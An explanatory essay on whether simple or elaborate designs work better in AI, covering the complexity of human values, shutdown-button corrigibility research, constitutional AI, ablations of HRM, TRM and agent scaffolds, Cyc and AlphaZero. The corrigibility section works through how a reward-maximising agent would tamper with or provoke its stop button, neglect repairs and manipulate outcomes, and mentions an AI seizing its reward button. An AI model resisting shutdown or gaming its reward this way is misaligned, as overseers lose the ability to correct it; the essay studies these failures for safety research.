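Barnett thought GPT-4 had made good progress on specifying which outcomes are good. A person can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a sensible answer. An AI that merely understands values might hide what it understands or lie, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4 for its judgements. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concluded that the complexity of value rules out writing a goal by hand but tells us little else about how hard alignment is.

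Yudkowsky answered in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and he cares about complexity because a complex goal is harder to get into the AI's preferences. One participant, trying to state the disagreement fairly, wrote that Barnett thinks there is now a very short pointer to human values, a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic responded that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short and would not solve the problem.

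The telephone comparison is only partly fair. A stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the AI's plans, thinks more slowly than the AI, and could not take in all the relevant information. A language model that is part of the AI would share the AI's knowledge and could evaluate each plan as the AI formed it. Another commenter on Barnett's post said that a goal's complexity matters relative to what the system already knows, which is close to Carlsmith's point about picking a goal from a numbered list of concepts.

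A short pointer to a goal must still identify the right goal. Yudkowsky has objected that a function that rates outcomes must exist physically somewhere. If a person expresses the ratings by pressing a button, the AI may learn to pursue button presses, and it could then drug the person or seize the button to get them. Barnett expects people to prevent this, because checking an AI's work is usually easier than doing it and other AI tools can help.

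The dispute also shows that a simple goal has an advantage only when developers have partial control over which goal an AI acquires, enough to specify a few dozen bits reliably but not thousands. Suppose they had no control, and each extra bit in a goal's description halved the chance of the AI acquiring it. A particular 50-bit goal would then turn up about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A 1,000-byte goal would be far less likely still, but the developers would fail in either case. If they could instead install any goal they could point to, they would succeed with both. Nobody knows whether developers of advanced AI will have partial control of this kind.

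### Corrigibility as a simpler goal

Some researchers who accept that human values are complex hope that corrigibility is simple. Yudkowsky suggested on Arbital that it might have a compact core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI, because it concerns how a flawed system should treat the people correcting it and does not depend on what those people value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* that a corrigible enough system will help its overseers make it more corrigible, so the design would not have to be exactly right at the start.

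Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how easy it would be to build such a system. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility conflicts with the normal logic of pursuing a goal, since an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to avoid being stopped. In his replies to Barnett, he added that concepts such as corrigibility and low impact play no part in everyday life, so a model trained on human text will not have learned them as human values. A commenter pointed out that people do write about these concepts, and that much of corrigibility means continuing to do what certain people say.

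*Corrigibility* (Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines rules that might make an agent accept a shutdown button. The agent would have to shut down when someone presses the button, avoid manipulating its operators, repair the button if it breaks, or at least report the fault, and ensure that any system it builds behaves the same way. None of the rules the paper examines meets all these requirements.

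In an illustrative example, an agent receives 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone stops it, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will press the stop button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Tampering with the button reduces the chance of a press to 1% but subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.8, so the agent tampers.

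The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. If shutdown is worth 20, however, the agent does best by provoking the operators into pressing the button. So the reward has to balance exactly. Let p be the chance of a press, N the expected value of the task if nobody presses, and S the expected value of shutting down if somebody does. If the agent gets a bonus of N − S whenever someone presses the button, its total expected value is

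(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

The result no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing one. This rule can be written in one line, but it fails in two ways.

The agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the button broken and 9.9 if it repairs it. For the same reason, it might build a helper that ignores the button.

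N also averages only the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Suppose a factory's output is worth 10 in good weeks and 2 in bad weeks, and both are equally common, so N is normally 6. If the agent installs a device that presses the button in every bad week, only good weeks remain in the average and N rises to 10. The factory produces no more than before, but the agent prefers this arrangement. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Calculating N as if nobody could press the button avoids this problem, but the agent still has no reason to repair the button.

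The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proposed a different short rule in *The Shutdown Problem*. He would train agents to prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. In the example with the 20% chance of a press, tampering lowers the value from 10 to 9.9 if the agent runs to the end, and from 0 to −0.1 if someone stops it. The agent leaves the button alone because tampering is worse whichever length it runs, and it does not trade one length against the other.

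Thornley and colleagues trained small agents along these lines in simple grid worlds, where an agent could collect coins and press a button that delayed its shutdown. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length while still collecting coins effectively. These agents are far from a system that understands its operators, and the rule covers only shutdown. The rule also doesn't solve the repair problem, because a repair with a penalty of 0.1 makes the outcome worse for every length of run.

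Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, covers more of the list by giving an agent five separate goals in a strict order of priority. The first four are safety goals: defer to people, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, and limit side effects. The agent's task comes last. Nayebi proves limits on how often such an agent violates the safety goals, even if it has learned each with small errors. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate them, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

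Five goals are far fewer than Frankena lists, which gives some support to the idea that corrigibility is simpler than human values. But truth and side effects are also everyday concepts with many borderline cases, and the proofs assume the agent has learned them almost correctly. A simple core of corrigibility may exist, but each one-line rule proposed so far leaves out something Soares and colleagues asked for.

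### One principle or a detailed list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model could learn good behaviour from one general principle in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They used a method in which one language model judges another's answers according to written principles called a constitution. The judgements are used to train a preference model, which scores each answer, and the scores can serve as rewards for training an assistant.

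For the detailed constitution, Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles against each of five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication; a tendency to take risks; and insistence on a personal identity. For the general constitution, they wrote nine versions of a single instruction to the judge, which was to prefer whatever was best for humanity, and picked one at random for each comparison.

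One of the general preference models learned from the same questions and answers as the detailed one, so only the constitution differed. The researchers tested the models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 examples, and counted how often each model scored the harmless answer higher than the risky one. The detailed constitution did slightly better on average, although the general one nearly matched it on some traits. The general principle did worst on personal identity, where the models chose correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggested that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

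The researchers trained preference models with between 6.4 billion and 175 billion parameters. On these traits, the general constitution worked well only at the largest size. A constitution that short was enough only for a model that already knew a lot about what harms people.

On ordinary harmful content, the best model based on the general principle beat both the detailed model and a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs of answers where four people had agreed which answer was less harmful. For the general model, the researchers had generated 97,706 questions about a wide range of possible bad traits. These questions may therefore have supplied some of the detail that the constitution lacked.

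Kundu and colleagues then trained one assistant on the general principle and human judgements of helpfulness, and another on an earlier constitution aimed at conventional harms. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and almost equally harmless. On 65 questions that an earlier assistant had repeatedly answered badly, the assistant trained on the general principle expressed much less desire for power or survival. The comparison did not include an assistant trained on the trait-specific list, so it does not show whether that list or the general principle produces the better assistant.

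A third assistant, trained on the general principle without any data on helpfulness, became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both general assistants also tended to answer "No" when asked whether they would make a statement, whatever its topic, because they avoided expressing opinions. These tests measured what the models said. Kundu and colleagues warned that removing the statements might not make a system reliably safer.

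They also warned that a general principle leaves the AI to interpret it. The model's reading of "best for humanity" depends on its training text, and probably on culture, language and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may not be able to detect the resulting bias before release. A person can easily read the short constitution, but most of the goal it specifies is in the model's parameters, which people cannot read.

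In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, longer constitution for its Claude models. It has more than 20,000 words, most of them explanation. The company wrote that a model needs to understand why its developers want certain behaviour to act well in new situations, and that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. A narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person.

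The constitution nevertheless contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to argue a model out of. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even if training has given Claude mistaken values. Anthropic thus treats something like corrigibility as a safeguard against errors in the rest of the document, and takes many pages to explain it.

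A long list of principles can contain redundant ones. *C3AI* (2025) describes a method for finding overlapping principles and keeping the most informative ones. Using 300 conversations, the method reduced 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution to 15. A model trained on the shorter list did well on safety tests and kept its general reasoning ability. About three quarters of the original principles were therefore unnecessary for these results, though the remaining 15 covered several kinds of cultural sensitivity as well as harm, freedom and equality.

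Longer specifications also need interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from leading companies. The models differed substantially in over 70,000 cases, many of which exposed contradictions or gaps in the companies' published specifications. Each added principle can settle some cases but conflict with another principle in others.

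## Experiments that remove or add parts

To check whether a design is needlessly complicated, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They keep the data and the rest of the system as constant as they can, so that a change in the score probably comes from the missing part. They can also add a part and test whether the system improves.

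### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) presented HRM, a small network with 27 million parameters whose design imitates the brain. After training on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, HRM solved very hard Sudokus, found paths through mazes, and scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

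HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once, and they repeat this sequence before the network gives an answer. An outer loop can feed both states back in, for up to 16 rounds in all, and during training the program corrects the answer after every round. Wang and colleagues credited the model's success to its hierarchy and its two speeds.

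ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Researchers then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles:

- They replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer, the type of network used in language models, of the same size. Without any tuning, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.
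- They varied the number of rounds in the outer loop. A second round added 13 points, and the score doubled between one round and eight.
- They trained a model with up to 16 rounds but allowed it only one round in the test. It scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one round, so the loop helps mainly during training.
- They removed the 560 training puzzles that were not part of the test. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from studying the worked examples of the test puzzles themselves.
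- They reduced the number of rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle from 1,000 to 300, with almost no loss. Even 30 copies came within 4% of the best score.

The two-level design therefore contributed little, but the outer loop and the altered copies contributed a lot. ARC Prize noted that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, which other researchers had published years earlier. As with the rectifier, a simpler design that gave much of the benefit already existed.

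In one of the foundation's tests, both increasing and decreasing the number of fast and slow steps lowered the score. But the ordinary transformer did nearly as well with no such steps, so a part can need careful adjustment without being necessary. Running only the first test could have misled someone into thinking that the hierarchy was finely adapted to the problem.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) repeated the comparison on Sudoku with networks of 25 to 28 million parameters. Two networks that refined a single state over 16 rounds solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 puzzles, and the better one slightly outperformed HRM. Two networks without repeated refinement solved almost none. The ranking of the networks that used refinement is uncertain because their scores depended heavily on when training stopped. Two epochs later, the two scores had fallen to 25.4%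 and 9.6% respectively. The difference between networks with and without repeated refinement is much too large to be explained by when training stopped.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept HRM's outer loop but discarded most of the rest, replacing its two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper also explained the two states more simply, as the current answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it repeats this cycle three times per round. It can distinguish the two tasks because it receives the puzzle only when it updates the notes.

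| | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million | 5 million for Sudoku, 19 million for larger grids |
| Hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the grid draws on every other position. Replacing it with a fixed pattern of connections gave the best result on Sudoku, whose grid has only 81 cells, but the resulting network solved none of the 900-cell mazes. Someone who had run this experiment only on Sudoku would have concluded that attention was harmful.

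Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed TRM's other parts one at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy on Sudoku |
|---|---|
| Final design | 87.4% |
| Two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many updates to the notes | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| No running average of the parameters | 79.9% |
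| Fewer updates per round | 73.7% |
| Training signal through only the last two updates | 56.5% |

The first three changes add parts, the other four remove something, and all seven lower the score. Two states work better than one or seven. With one state, the network has to store both its answer and its intermediate results in that state.

The largest drop in performance comes from the last change, which restores a shortcut from HRM. Wang and colleagues had sent the training signal back through only the last two of the six updates in each round. A theorem justifies this if the states have already settled to fixed values, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they probably had not. TRM sends the signal back through seven updates, which simplifies the argument for the design by removing this doubtful assumption but takes more memory and computation. TRM's advantage on Sudoku depends on this change,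 since with the shortcut restored it does little better than HRM, despite its other simplifications.

Two further simplifications she tried caused a massive drop in accuracy: making the input and output layers share their parameters, and removing the mechanism that decides when to move on to another training puzzle. She suspects that small networks did better because 1,000 examples are too few for a larger network, which memorises them instead of learning the rule. She says she has no theory to explain why repeated refinement helps so much.

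*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) found that a substantial part of TRM's ARC score comes from a procedure outside the network, in which the program makes altered copies of each test puzzle, solves them all, and takes the most common answer. ARC Prize had found that voting over many copies made little difference to HRM, so the same part can matter more in one system than in another.

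TRM, which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, is a good example of a simpler design beating a more complicated one, HRM. But the simplest design in the comparison was a 27-million-parameter network that predicted its answer in one step. It solved no Sudokus or mazes and 21.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A researcher choosing on simplicity alone before HRM existed would have picked that network. Jolicoeur-Martineau could see which parts to remove because she started from a working system.

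Small networks also fell well short of the best scores. In her own comparison, a purpose-built system around xAI's Grok 4, a language model with an estimated 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1. That system had vastly more training data and computation, so its score doesn't contradict the ablations. TRM was efficient for its size, but the gap shows that it wasn't the best available way to solve the puzzles.

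### Scaffolds around language models

A scaffold is the ordinary software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Researchers can remove parts of a scaffold without retraining the model. The SWE-agent project did this with mini-SWE-agent, a program for fixing software. The agent is about 100 lines of Python, with another 100 for supporting code. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model indicates that the problem is fixed.

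With this scaffold, a model can solve over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in real software. The full SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that search for documents, generate several solutions or review their own work, so SWE-bench uses this one scaffold to compare language models. Entries on the full leaderboard also use different models, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much an elaborate scaffold would improve the score of the model that reached 74%. The scaffold's 200 lines also rely on a lot of other software, because the model can use every program installed on the computer through the command line. The designers therefore did not need to write special tools for searching and editing files.

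*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test because it keeps the model fixed. It compared one agent with six scaffolds in which several agents work together. All of them used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same tools and scoring, and each ran three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. The single agent solved 76.65% of the problems. One scaffold, EvoAgent, solved 79.70%, or about 100 more problems per run, and beat the single agent every time. The other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 percentage points lower than the single agent.

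The averages combine tasks with very different results. One of the five losing scaffolds, in which agents debate their answers, scored 9.67 points higher than the single agent on short programming problems but 1.96 points lower overall, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. Another, ChatEval, scored 22.25 points higher on a test of following instructions but still lower overall, and it used 4.34 times as many tokens. A developer who needed only one of these abilities might reasonably choose the more complicated scaffold.

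Several agents can also outperform one simply because they use more tokens for reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both arrangements the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat the groups. They offer an explanation from information theory. When one agent reads the evidence and describes it to another, the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence did, and it may contain less. A single agent still has the evidence. This argument concerns only how much information an agent has. A model can also misuse that information, so dividing a long text among several agents might still help.

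*PACE* (2026) breaks down Tran and Kiela's results by reasoning budget. With 100 tokens, debating agents led by 7.7 points, but the limit cut off both designs' reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent led by 1.2 points, and with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, it led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. An experimenter could therefore favour either design by choosing the budget.

Whether extra agents help also depends on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and scaffolds, with one single-agent and four multi-agent arrangements. In a summary of an earlier round of 180 combinations, Kim and Liu (2026) report that several agents do much better than one on tasks that divide into independent parts, and worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. Their statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of tasks not used to fit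 it. This rule is more useful than a general preference for fewer agents, because a designer can use it to judge when extra agents will help.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing a language model called GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold (ARC Prize's term is "harness") and 99.9% with another.

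The Standard harness lets the model carry notes from one turn to the next, but the model has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features designed by OpenAI. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning per turn and recorded the score and the total cost.

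| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The added features raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort, and lowered the cost each time. This seems to be a clear case of a more complex scaffold doing better. The software does have more features, although OpenAI described them as two settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reported that they had helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

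But the model's work became simpler. With the Standard harness, it has to decide what it will need later, write it down, and reconstruct its plan from those notes at the next turn. The Provider Adapter removes most of this work. On the games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster. The Provider Adapter has more features but takes fewer steps to solve a game, so whether it counts as simpler depends on the measure used.

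The Provider Adapter is harder to understand than the Standard harness because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves, while people can read the Standard harness's notes. A developer who cares about supervising the system may therefore prefer the Standard harness, despite its lower score.

The Standard harness also allows a fair comparison between companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so both the model and the harness made a large difference.

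More machinery does not always help on these games. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, one winning entry scored best with all its extra machinery turned off. In a different test of GPT-6 Astra, the scaffold let the model write and run its own code, and the model built much of the machinery itself. For a game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human designers did not have to anticipate any of these programs, but anyone who wanted to understand the whole system would have to read them.

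### Webb's decision trees

In 1996, Geoffrey Webb tested Occam's razor by adding parts to a trained system. Many researchers believed that when two classifiers agree on all the training data, the simpler one is usually more accurate on new data. Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* used decision trees, which classify things through a series of questions. A standard program called C4.5 built the trees and stopped adding questions once a tree fitted the training data well enough.

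Webb noticed that this leaves large regions without any training examples, and that the tree labels them almost by accident. He gave an example with ten objects, three positive and seven negative, each described by two numbers, A and B. C4.5 separates them with a single test, labeling everything with A of at most 5 as positive. No object has both A of at most 5 and B above 5, but the tree labels that region positive too, even though all five objects with B above 5 are negative.

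Webb's program uses the formula (P + 1)/(T + 2) to compare the evidence for each label, where T is the number of objects in a group and P is the number with that label. The formula gives 4/5, or 0.80, for the three positive objects and 6/7, or about 0.86, for the five negative ones. The program therefore adds a question about B and labels the empty region negative. The resulting tree is larger but classifies every training example as before.

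He tested this on 13 real datasets, mostly medical, and split each into training and test data 100 times. The trees usually grew by about half. On each dataset he compared the accuracy of the original and larger trees twice, once starting from C4.5's full tree and once from its pruned tree, which made 26 comparisons. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in 2. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, but there were too many for chance to explain easily.

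In tests on a set of diabetes data, the number of questions in a tree was a poor guide to accuracy. The original tree had about 165 nodes (questions and final labels) and was 70.2% accurate. Pruning cut it to 112 nodes and raised its accuracy to 72.2%. Webb's program then enlarged the pruned tree to about 164 nodes and raised its accuracy to 72.8%. The last tree is almost the same size as the first but 2.6 percentage points more accurate, because its questions are in better places.

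Webb's program added a question only when the data supported it, so he was not recommending complexity for its own sake. He also accepted that simple trees are easier to understand, explain and use. He described earlier experiments by Patrick Murphy on artificial problems, in which a preference for simple or complex trees worked well when it matched the complexity of the true rule. The razor therefore fails as a general rule about accuracy, though it may still succeed on many problems.

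### What ablations can miss

An ablation needs a working system to start from, and its result depends on whether researchers remove the part before or after training. When Rodrigues and Kang kept the slow module's state at zero in a trained HRM, its accuracy on Sudoku cells fell by 19.3 points, and doing the same to the fast module had a similar effect. Yet networks trained from the start with only one state do about as well as HRM. This particular network had therefore come to rely on both modules, even though the task does not require both.

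Removing parts one at a time can also make a necessary part look useless. Suppose a system has two checks that catch the same faults. Removing either check changes nothing, so two separate ablations would suggest that the system needs neither. If the developers then removed both, those faults would get through.

Tests of ordinary performance may also fail to reveal what a part does. Suppose a safety mechanism matters in one run out of 10,000. A test of 500 runs has about a 95% chance of containing no such case, since 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The mechanism would then seem to contribute nothing, and if it slowed the system down, removing it would look like an improvement. To find out what it does, the developers would have to create such a case deliberately, which requires knowing in advance what one looks like.

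Results may not carry over to a different scale either. A network trained on 1,000 Sudokus did better with two layers than with four, and debating agents lost their advantage when the token budget rose from 100 to 500. Developers can repeat such tests whenever they enlarge a system, as long as a failed test does no serious harm.

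## The record of simple and elaborate AI designs

The history of AI allows a broader comparison than an ablation of one system, because research programmes spent decades on opposite ideas of how complicated an intelligent system has to be. In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who worked on language understanding, called the two camps "neats" and "scruffies". The neats expected a few principles, usually from logic or mathematics, to account for intelligence. The scruffies, among whom Schank counted himself, expected to need many unrelated mechanisms, so they wrote much of a program's knowledge by hand and adjusted the program until it behaved well.

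Deep learning does not clearly belong to either camp. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook that the neats had won. By 2021 they had changed their minds, because deep learning applies a tidy mathematical rule but needs a lot of trial and error to work.

### Minsky and Pinker on many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, set out the scruffy position in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as a huge number of small agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put. Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down and competes with Builder for control of the child. Minsky thought human intelligence comes from having so many different mechanisms rather than from any single perfect principle.

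The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar view for different reasons in an exchange with Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that goals have to be built in and that no physical system knows every law of the world around it, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than a "wonder algorithm".

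Aaronson answered that a simulation of Einstein's brain running 1,000 times faster would clearly count as superintelligent. Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. For example, if each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search 1,000 times faster reaches theories only about 10 bits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson objected that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for skipping nearly all the candidates as well as the extra speed.

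Different goals may well require different mechanisms, but Pinker's conclusion also assumes that people must design each mechanism separately. They need not if one learning algorithm can produce them all. Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate such writing. People now routinely use language models for both. This counts against the idea that engineers must build a new gadget for each job, though it does not settle whether a trained model contains one mechanism or thousands.

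### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the most ambitious scruffy project in 1984, after two of his earlier programs had stopped making useful discoveries. His Automated Mathematician (1976) started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers but then drifted into trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it also eventually stopped producing useful ones. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. He thought there were no "Maxwell's equations" of thought and that somebody would have to write the knowledge down.

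In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his staff had entered, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. By then the project had taken 100 person-years of work, and the staff had written about a million such statements covering some 100,000 concepts.

Cyc's staff wrote each statement in a logical language, and reasoning programs combined the statements to answer questions. A program that could handle any statement was too slow for the large collection, so they added faster ones for particular kinds of problem. Cyc had two reasoning programs in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the staff switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

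Gaps in Cyc's knowledge caused odd mistakes. The system once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because it had been given the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

| Year | Statements in Cyc | Lenat's estimate or forecast |
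|---|---|---|
| 1986 | | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years to finish |
| 1995 | 1 million | Cyc would start learning by reading within about ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million statements by 2007 |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95% of the way to learning for itself |

Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes a retrospective by Yuxi Liu, who estimated from archives that Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million statements. That is roughly $7 a statement. Liu judged that the project had failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

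Cyc had paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it flagged possible insider dealing after inferring from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and so presumably knew each other. At the Cleveland Clinic it helped researchers search heart surgery records. Lenat said 95% of the statements Cyc used there were already in the system, which suggests the general knowledge had some value. But conventional database and expert-system software could do similar work, and Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, so outsiders could not tell how much its common sense contributed.

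Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Lenat's Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), signed by more than 30 researchers, notes that AI researchers still want a comprehensive store of knowledge like the one Lenat planned.

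Cyc's failure is good evidence against writing common sense by hand in a logical language, but not against complexity in the finished system. Cyc grew to about 100 times Lenat's 1986 estimate, and the number of statements was still doubling every six years or so. A continuing need for special cases suggests that a design has the wrong concepts, and Cyc fits that pattern, but everyday knowledge may really be that large. At a generous 100 bytes each, Cyc's 30 million statements fill 3 gigabytes, while Kimi K2 fills about a terabyte, over 300 times as much. The systems that succeeded where Cyc failed are therefore far more complex than Cyc, but people did not have to write their contents by hand.

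### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs went in the opposite direction. Each version contained less human knowledge than the one before.

| Program | Removed | Added | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | | Networks trained on about 30 million positions from human games, hand-made descriptions of the board, and a search through possible moves | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
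| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, most of the hand-made descriptions, and quick simulated games during the search | One deeper network in place of separate ones for choosing moves and judging positions | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. A larger version beat a later AlphaGo, called Master, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017–2018) | Use of the Go board's symmetry, and contests to select the best network | Chess and shogi | Won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6 against the chess program Stockfish. Won 61% of Go games against AlphaGo Zero |
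| MuZero (2019–2020) | The rules of the game during the search | A learned model of the game | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo Zero used a network to identify promising moves in a position and estimate who would win. A search then explored those moves several turns ahead, which usually produced a better choice than the network alone. After each game, the program adjusted the network to bring its move predictions closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

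DeepMind changed AlphaGo's network at the same time as it stopped using human games, so the 100–0 score does not show how much those games had been holding AlphaGo back. DeepMind therefore also trained the new network on human games. This version was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day. AlphaGo also became stronger when DeepMind used a single network both to choose moves and to predict the winner, and when it replaced the old type of network with a deeper one that had extra connections between its layers. These two changes helped about equally, but only the first favours simplicity.

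MuZero is harder to classify as simple or elaborate. AlphaZero could try out moves during its search because its programmers had supplied the rules. MuZero instead uses three learned functions. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and returns a new list and any points scored. The third takes a list, suggests moves and estimates the outcome. DeepMind trained these functions only to predict scores, outcomes and good moves, so the lists need not resemble the board.

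A programmer can write the rules of chess in a few hundred lines of exact, readable code. MuZero replaced those rules with millions of learned parameters, which made it a more complicated chess program than AlphaZero but no stronger. The learned parameters are useful in games such as Atari's, where the program isn't given rules to search with. DeepMind made the design more general, which can make it more complicated for a single game.

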